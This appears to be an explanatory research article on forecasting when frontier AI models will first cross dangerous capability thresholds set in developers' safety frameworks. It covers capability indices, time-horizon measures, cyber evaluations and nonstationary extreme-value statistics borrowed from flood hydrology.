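# Forecasting when AI models will first cross dangerous capability thresholds under nonstationary progress

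## Capability thresholds and what it means to forecast the first crossing

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have promised extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems unaided. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers such a promise. Safeguards take time to build, and developers have promised to have some in place before release or even during training. A developer therefore has reason to ask in advance how likely its next model is to reach a threshold that no model has reached. Forecasting the first crossing means estimating that probability from the record of earlier models. The record is short, and the pace of progress has changed within it.

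### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and ties safeguards to them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's review, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed that December with a document meant to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023), so forecasting was part of the idea almost from the start. Sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had published one, and nine of those twelve used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

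*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if those safeguards are missing. The capability in the "if" half is called a tripwire, or capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability threshold. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. "Critical" covers abilities that open "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A zero-day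 exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

For a High model, OpenAI promises strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. This difference matters to forecasters because a developer that finds at the end of training that its model is High can still keep its promise by delaying the launch, but if the model is Critical, the developer has already spent weeks or months in the period the safeguards were supposed to cover. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at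 Critical for cybersecurity.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents and now have some legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to regulators. A framework template by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a heading for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%. It also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. Such vagueness hurts forecasting, because if two careful people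 could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can also disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Capability, compute and risk

AI policy also uses two other kinds of threshold, and the three are easy to confuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes them by what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk. Developers plan their own training runs, so they can predict early and accurately when they will cross such a threshold. But compute is a poor proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

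A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as a combination of likelihood and severity. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. AI developers have nothing as definite. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses a much lower level of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both specify a severity but no probability, so neither is a complete risk threshold. All twelve companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they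 would tolerate.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is easier to assess than the harm it will cause and a better indicator of danger than the size of its training run. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then act mainly on the capability thresholds. A forecast of a crossing therefore covers only the model's abilities, while actual harm also depends on the safeguards, the attackers and the people defending against them.

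### Four quantities and two meanings of "first"

Someone who asks "When will a model cross the threshold?" could be asking for any of at least four different numbers. A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose capability is measured on a single scale, the threshold is 100, and a developer's best model scores 92, leaving a gap of 8 points. Call each step from one best model to the next a generation, and the gain in that step a jump. Suppose each jump is equally likely to be 5 or 10 points, whatever the previous jump was.

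The next generation crosses the threshold if its jump is at least as large as the gap. Here the chance of that is one half, because a jump of 10 suffices and a jump of 5 does not. A developer about to start a training run needs this probability most.

The waiting time is the number of generations until the first crossing. If the next model gains only 5 points and reaches 97, either possible jump will take its successor over the threshold. The wait is therefore one or two generations, each with probability one half, and averages 1.5. Converting that to months also requires a forecast of how often new generations arrive.

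Overshoot is how far above the threshold the first model to cross it lands. In the example, that model lands at 102 with probability three quarters (by a single jump of 10, or by two jumps of 5) and at 107 with probability one quarter. Overshoot matters mainly when there is more than one threshold. If a second, more serious threshold is at 105, there is a one-in-four chance that the first model past the lower threshold is also past the upper one, and a developer that prepared only for the lower threshold would not have the safeguards that model requires.

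The last quantity is the date on which the developer recognises the crossing. People make that judgement from test results, so it can come before or after the crossing itself. Recognition comes late when tests miss an ability. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, as a lower bound on what the model can do. Recognition can also come early, or without any crossing, since OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research based on what it expected from future models. Some thresholds also have a delay built into their definition, because they require progress to be sustained and nobody can confirm that on the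 day it begins. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that the AI produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

A forecast that resolves on a company's announcement is therefore partly a forecast of how the company makes decisions. That is a legitimate thing to predict, but the probability of an announcement can differ a lot from the probability that the model has the capability.

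"First" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the first crossing by a particular developer's models or by anyone's. The first crossing by anyone comes no later than the first by a given developer, and it can be much more likely in a given period. If three developers each have a 20% chance of crossing with their next model, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Independence is doubtful, however, because developers use similar methods and hardware and borrow each other's ideas. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 20%. The true chance is presumably somewhere between the two, but it is hard to estimate where.

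A developer scheduling its own safeguards needs to forecast when one of its own models will first cross a threshold, while a government preparing hospitals or power grids needs to forecast the first crossing by any developer's model. The distinction also affects what developers promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) observes that overall catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so a first crossing elsewhere may change what such a company thinks it has to do.

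### Nonstationary progress

A quantity is nonstationary when its probability distribution changes over time, so that past frequencies mislead about the future. River flooding is the classic case. A town's river might have risen above six metres six times in a hundred years, an average of 6% a year. But if five of those floods came in the last thirty years, after builders paved over farmland upstream and rain began to run off faster, the recent rate is one year in six. If the paving continues, next year's risk is higher still. A flood wall designed from the hundred-year average would give the town less protection than intended.

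AI progress is nonstationary in several ways at once, and they do different damage to a forecast.

Forecasting a first crossing is harder because the rate of progress changes. If progress is steady, a forecaster can divide the remaining gap by the yearly gain to estimate when a model will reach the threshold. If the rate then doubles, a gap that was expected to take two years to close takes only one. A doubled rate is also one of the conditions under which Anthropic counts its AI-research threshold as met, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at baseline, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report imply an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold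 had not been crossed by mid-July.

The spread of the jumps also changes, which can affect the chance of a crossing even when the average jump stays the same. With the same 8-point gap, the next model has no chance of crossing if every jump is exactly 5 points, but a one-half chance if jumps are 1 or 9 points with equal probability, even though the average is still 5. More frequent releases also tend to make each jump smaller, which lowers the chance of a crossing per generation but not necessarily per year. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever".

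A test on which models score close to 100% cannot measure further progress, and a new test has no history from which to draw a trend. OpenAI had this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company also worried that the model had seen the material in training, and it describes building a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Karnofsky anticipated the general problem in 2024, noting that a model's failure on an easy test is reassuring, but a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

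Finally, the danger implied by a given test score can rise or fall over time. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps, can make an unchanged model more dangerous, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep checking their safeguards after release. Defenders also adapt. In Karnofsky's example, a model that is good at fraud might cause a few early incidents, after which banks invest in detection and the potential for fraud shrinks. Developers have limited one source of change by fixing a baseline year for comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise each time ordinary software improves, although attackers and defenders can still change.

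Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its own framework. These are changes in policy rather than progress, but a forecast that does not name the version of the threshold it uses may have no agreed answer.

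### Why there is no frequency to count

Flood forecasters can use records of past floods, but before a first crossing, the record contains only models that stayed below the threshold. Later models will mostly stay above it, so the full history of any one threshold will usually contain only one change, from below to above.

Standard methods for estimating the probability of an event that has never occurred do badly for forecasting a first crossing. Laplace's rule of succession, a common one, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and uses the resulting fraction of successes as the probability that the next generation crosses. After ten generations without a crossing, it gives 1/12, about 8%. After twenty, it gives 1/22, less than 5%. The estimate therefore falls with each new generation even as the models get closer to the threshold. The rule also ignores how far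 the best model is from the threshold, so it gives the same answer whether that model is 1 point short or 50.

Pooling data from different thresholds is of limited help. There are few crossings to pool, and helping a novice with biology, attacking hardened software and speeding up AI research are such different abilities that the delay before one crossing is weak evidence about the delay before the next. Forecasters also lack a long record of disasters to work back from. Stelling and colleagues contrast AI with older dangerous industries, whose safety practices grew out of accidents, and point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little opportunity to learn that way.

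Even if ten generations of models have all stayed below a threshold, the nine measured gains between them are evidence of how large the tenth might be. To use them, a forecaster needs a scale on which a gain of a given size means roughly the same thing between two early models as between two recent ones.

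## Putting capability on a scale that can be extrapolated

Most published measures of AI ability give the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. Percentages are easy to read but hard to extrapolate, because they can't exceed 100%. For example, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by 2025. A straight line through those two figures passes 100% a couple of years later.

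Benchmark scores change little with ability near the bottom and top of their range. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American test, published in July 2026, with 41 tasks in which a model could try to make a target system run code of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, succeeded on an average of 20 tasks, while a leading open-weight model succeeded on none. A score of zero doesn't show whether the model narrowly failed every task or came nowhere near. Once models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and large gains in ability barely move the score. Errors in benchmarks are common and can put the highest achievable score below 100%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research organisation Epoch AI reached a verdict on four benchmarks in one round of reviews and rated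 three of them flawed.

Benchmark scores extrapolate better as odds of success than as percentages. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Multiplying them by nine again gives 9:1, a score of 90%, and doing so a third time gives a score of about 99%. The percentage gains shrink from 40 points to 9, although ability has risen by the same amount each time. A capability index applies this idea to many benchmarks at once.

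### A capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model m an ability, C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs as ability increases, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

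The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimated the first three abilities, and the last belongs to an invented successor to GPT-5.

| Model | Ability | Score on easier benchmark (difficulty 1.5) | Score on harder benchmark (difficulty 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 60% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 87% | 1.6% |
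| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 20% |
| Invented successor | 3.20 | 99.9% | 69% |

The step from GPT-5 to its successor adds less than one percentage point on the easier benchmark and 49 points on the harder one. Someone watching only one of them would think progress had either stopped or suddenly accelerated. On the ability scale, the step is 0.55 units, a little more than half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

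The formula also lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose GPT-4 took only the easier benchmark and GPT-5 only the harder one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took both, and the difference between its scores implies that the benchmarks are 1.5 units apart in difficulty, which is enough to place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

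The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A single ECI value means nothing by itself, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Some evidence supports this. The formula contains no dates, yet the best models' estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), though the slope seems to have changed in 2024.

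The index's difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. Ho and colleagues also think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capability thresholds are usually both new and hard, so a forecaster who uses such a test's estimated difficulty to set a threshold may set it too high and predict that models will cross it later than they do.

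The other weakness is that one number cannot show that a model is better at some things than others. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI for separate fields. As Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. The ranking of the two models depends on which version a forecaster uses, and neither version measures hacking or biology.

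### Time horizons

The time horizon has a unit that people can picture. METR, which developed the measure, times skilled people on each task and uses the result as the task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

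Here t is the time a human expert needs, β is the slope and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The formula has the same form as the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

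A two-hour 50% horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours. That rate is an average, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

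Extrapolating a time horizon assumes that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing a nonlinear relation between human completion time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase. A trend fitted across the 2-to-30-minute range may therefore overstate the pace of progress. Thresholds now concern much longer tasks, where each doubling adds a nearly equal amount of difficulty as far as the data go.

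Human timings are another source of error. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every five months, an error of that size shifts the date at which a model reaches a fixed task length by six months, even if the trend is exactly right.

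Recent values are very uncertain because long tasks are scarce. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

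A forecaster can try to work around the shortage by estimating the horizon from the index. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), where C_m is the model's score on the index. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, reasonably close to METR's figure. But because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.2 in C_m doubles or halves the estimate. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

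### Scales for cyber and biology

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for cybersecurity. AISI gave models self-contained hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released that spring exceeded this trend.

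The test also has too few hard tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon at all. Keeping the limit makes models comparable, but it understates what each can do, and an attacker could use more tokens.

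*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the 50% horizons of two models from early 2026 at just over three hours and finds that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The horizon of one of these models, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a larger budget of 10 million tokens. That increase equals about ten months of progress on the trend, so a forecast of a cyber horizon has to state the token budget.

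AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through in many steps. Ranges are more realistic than isolated tasks, but the two kinds of test can place the same model at different points on the scale. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the isolated tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges, a difference of about three months. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built. The latest cyber result is therefore another case where models reached the top of a test, and the published horizons in hours date from months earlier.

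Biology appears to have no equivalent public scale. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Because models already outperform the experts, that comparison leaves little room to track further progress. The laboratory result is closer to OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which is about help for novices. To measure that help, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not, which is slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. A horizon based on what the model does alone would not measure how much it helps novices.

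### From a number to a worded threshold

AISI says its cyber trend does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Thresholds are defined in words, so someone has to decide where each one falls on the scale.

The zero-day test in OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to produce working exploits of all severity levels, in many hardened systems, without human help. To place this test on a time-horizon scale, a forecaster must first turn it into specific tasks. A flaw in an obscure office router and a chain of flaws that takes over an up-to-date web browser are both zero-days, but the second takes far more work. "Many" is not quantified, and "without human help" could still allow a person to choose the target. The forecaster must then estimate how long the chosen tasks take skilled people and decide how often a model must succeed to count as able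 to do them.

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, and experts judge that suitable tasks take a skilled person between 40 and 640 hours. (These hour figures are invented.) The threshold is then between one and five doublings away. At 4.7 months per doubling, the model would cross it in five months to two years. If "can" means succeeding 80% of the time instead of half, and the success curve has a slope of 0.6, the threshold is another 2.3 doublings away and the latest crossing is almost three years off. But OpenAI's wording sets no limit on tokens. If a larger budget lengthens this model's horizon by as much as it did GPT-5.3 Codex's, the horizon is already 68 hours, and on the easiest reading the model has crossed. The crossing could therefore have happened already or be almost three years away, even though the example assumes that the rate of progress is known exactly.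 A forecaster who puts the threshold at one point on the scale hides most of the uncertainty, so it is better to give each plausible location a probability.

Past decisions about which models crossed a threshold can narrow the range of ECI scores where it might lie. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity, had an ECI of 166 in Lee's figures, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. If OpenAI judged both correctly, the threshold was above 162 and no higher than 166, at least for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, which is within that range, and it has a different mix of skills, so we can't tell from its score whether it crossed the threshold. Before any model has crossed a threshold, past decisions can give only a lower bound.

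Tests that match the definition's wording more closely also help. AISI's earlier ranges were small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered, far from hardened systems. The range that models compromised in December had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so they could not succeed by finding a weakness the designers had left. That result bears directly on the zero-day part of the definition, but it is weaker evidence about "many" systems or "all severity levels" because it comes from one range.

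Real work is usually messier than a test, which is a reason to place thresholds higher on the scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons inferred from the ECI with data on work inside two AI companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about two years at AISI's pace.

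The discount for office work is probably too large for a danger threshold in hacking, but it is hard to tell by how much. An employee has to do the tasks the job brings, while an attacker can pick targets that suit the model, try repeatedly and ignore the failures.

### When the scale itself changes

Saturated tests need replacing, and the replacement can change the scale. METR's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has more tasks than version 1.0, and in March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Epoch AI has rebuilt the ECI as a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI also updates the underlying results from time to time, which can change the scores of existing models. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 points in Lee's figures and 166 in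 those of Mantell and Stewart, a difference equal to half the width of the bracket around OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, built largely on internal benchmarks, and according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the scores on this version are not directly comparable with the public ones. A forecast that a model will reach 170 therefore needs to specify the index and the edition.

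Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones but ended up auditing the evidence that such forecasts rely on. The audit covers public records up to 12 August 2026 for 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. Costa selected these systems for the audit instead of surveying the whole field, so the percentages describe only their public records.

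Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the closed systems, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026, and METR had measured no open-weight system in the sample. Forecasters who predict compute growth and then convert compute into a horizon to get a date therefore have only seven points for fitting the conversion, none from a model released in 2026. Their forecast may look precise even though the relation between compute and horizon has since changed. The problem is worst for outsiders, because developers know how much compute their own models used.

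The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from one programme, METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equally represented sources. The 52 results share tasks, human timings and methods of calculation. If METR's timings are off by a common factor, all 52 horizons will be wrong, and more results from the programme will not correct the error. A forecast that treats these results as independent will therefore give too narrow a range of dates.

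Seven systems had horizons on both versions of METR's scale. Costa fitted a line between the logarithms of the two sets and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. With a slope of 1, moving to the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months on the old version and a threshold is four doublings away on the new one. A forecaster who applies the old pace to the new version will expect the crossing in 28 months. Converting the pace first gives 23 months, with a range of 20 to 27 months based on the slope's confidence interval.

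The sample has only seven systems, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The method also assumes the old horizons were measured without error, which tends to pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the true slope may be somewhat higher. For two versions of a knowledge test, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope was close to 1 when Costa expressed the scores in log-odds and 1.3 in plain percentages, so the choice of units alone can determine whether a change of test seems to matter.

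Costa does not rule out forecasting. A trend over release dates can be useful even without compute figures, and an agent benchmark can be informative even though it changes. Forecasters can still predict a result on a particular version of a test if they specify the model's tools and token budget and link old and new versions through models tested on both. "The best model will have an 80% horizon of eight hours on AISI's isolated cyber tasks, at 2.5 million tokens each, by June" was such a forecast while the suite still had tasks hard enough to settle it. Forecasting that "AI will be able to hack hardened systems by June" also requires an estimate, with its own range of error, of what test result corresponds to that ability.

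## Exceedance probabilities when the distribution moves

Hydrologists routinely estimate the chance that a river will rise above a level it has never reached. Forecasters can adapt the hydrologists' methods to AI models that are approaching a capability threshold or that rarely succeed at a dangerous task. An exceedance probability is the chance that a quantity goes above a given level in a given period, usually a year for rivers. The textbook methods assume that this chance stays the same from year to year. Hydrologists have extended them to rivers where it changes, but they disagree about when the extension improves a forecast.

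### The stationary case

Suppose a town has 80 years of records for its river, and the water has never passed six metres. Counting the floods above six metres gives a useless probability estimate of zero. The heights of the lower floods are more useful, because they show how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher. Extreme value statistics uses that pattern to estimate probabilities for levels beyond the record.

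The block maxima method keeps only the highest level from each year. A yearly maximum is the largest of many daily values, and a theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many values approximately follows one family of distributions, much as the average of many values tends towards the bell curve. The family is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

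P(yearly maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets the typical yearly maximum, and the scale s sets how much the maxima vary. The shape ξ controls how slowly the probability of very large values falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/s)). A positive shape gives a heavier tail, while a negative shape puts an upper limit on the river's level.

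The shape matters most for the rarest events, as these levels for a location of 0 and a scale of 1 show.

| Shape ξ | Level with a 1% chance per year | Level with a 0.01% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 |

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, fitted a GEV distribution to the heaviest daily winter rainfall in each of 75 years at Manjimup, Western Australia. They estimated a shape parameter of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.09, so even that much data left it unclear whether the tail was close to a Gumbel distribution's or much heavier. Dutch dike designers work with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, where an error of 0.1 in the shape parameter changes the estimate by more than half.

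The block-maxima method discards the second-highest flood of a bad year, even if it was higher than anything in most other years. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every peak above a fixed cut-off, the "threshold" in its name, which is set below the dangerous level and low enough for the river to have passed it many times. The analyst estimates how often peaks pass the cut-off and by how much. If the cut-off is high enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape parameter ξ. If the river passes the cut-off twice a year on average, and one in 200 of those peaks also passes six metres, the expected rate of six-metre floods is 0.01 a year.

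If floods arrive independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−r). This is almost equal to r when floods are rare, but falls below it as they become more common, because some years contain two or more. A river that passes some level once a year on average does so in only about 63% of years. If floods cluster in wet years, the percentage is lower still.

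When the yearly exceedance probability p is constant, hydrologists call 1/p the return period. A flood level with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year has a return period of 100 years, so it is called the "100-year flood". The chance of at least one such flood in N years is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 39.5% over 50 years and 63% over 100.

All of this assumes that the river and the climate stay the same. Chance's *Quantifying the Risk of Extreme Events Under Climate Change* quotes Emil Gumbel, after whom the distribution is named, who wrote in 1941 that the theory applies only if the climate does not change systematically and the river basin does not change in important ways, during either the observations or the forecast period.

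### Letting the distribution move

The simplest way to handle a moving distribution is to let the GEV parameters change with time, so that analysts can calculate a different exceedance probability for each year. Rootzén and Katz tried linear trends in all three parameters at Manjimup, where the climate has been getting drier, and kept only the trend in the location parameter, which fell by 0.17 mm a year.

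They can also tie the parameters to a physical driver. Take a river whose floods get higher because builders are paving over the land that drains into it. Suppose the location parameter rises by 0.05 for each 1% of that land they pave, and they pave 1% a year. A model with paving as the driver fits the past as well as one with a time trend of 0.05 a year. But if the local council bans further paving, the driver model predicts that floods will stop getting higher, while the time trend keeps rising. TU Delft's teaching notes *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* point out that an analyst can express the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded as a function of either time or a driver, but can only calculate a waiting time from probabilities that depend on time. To get a date from the paving model, the analyst must therefore also forecast the paving.

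Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, showed how to calculate the wait when the probability changes. Let p_t be the exceedance probability in year t. For the first exceedance to happen in year x, the river must stay below the level in every earlier year and then pass it in year x. If the years are independent apart from the trend, the probability of that is

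P(first exceedance in year x) = p_x × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(x−1))

When all the p_t are equal, this is the geometric distribution, which describes the number of tries until a first success. The mean wait is the sum, over all x, of x times this probability. An equivalent and easier sum is 1 + (1 − p_1) + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + …, since each further year adds to the wait only if the river has stayed below the level so far.

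As an example, let the yearly maximum follow a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1, and let a given level have a 1% exceedance probability in year 1. That level is 4.6 units above the starting location. If the location rises by 0.05 a year, the exceedance probability in year t is 1 − exp(−0.01005 × e^(0.05(t − 1))), which grows by about 5% a year while it is small. It is 1.05% in year 2 and 1.10% in year 3. The probability that the first exceedance comes in year 3 is therefore 0.0110 × 0.99 × 0.9895, or 1.08%.

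| Year | Exceedance probability that year | Chance of at least one exceedance so far | The same chance with no trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 28.6% | 18.2% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 49.5% | 26.0% |
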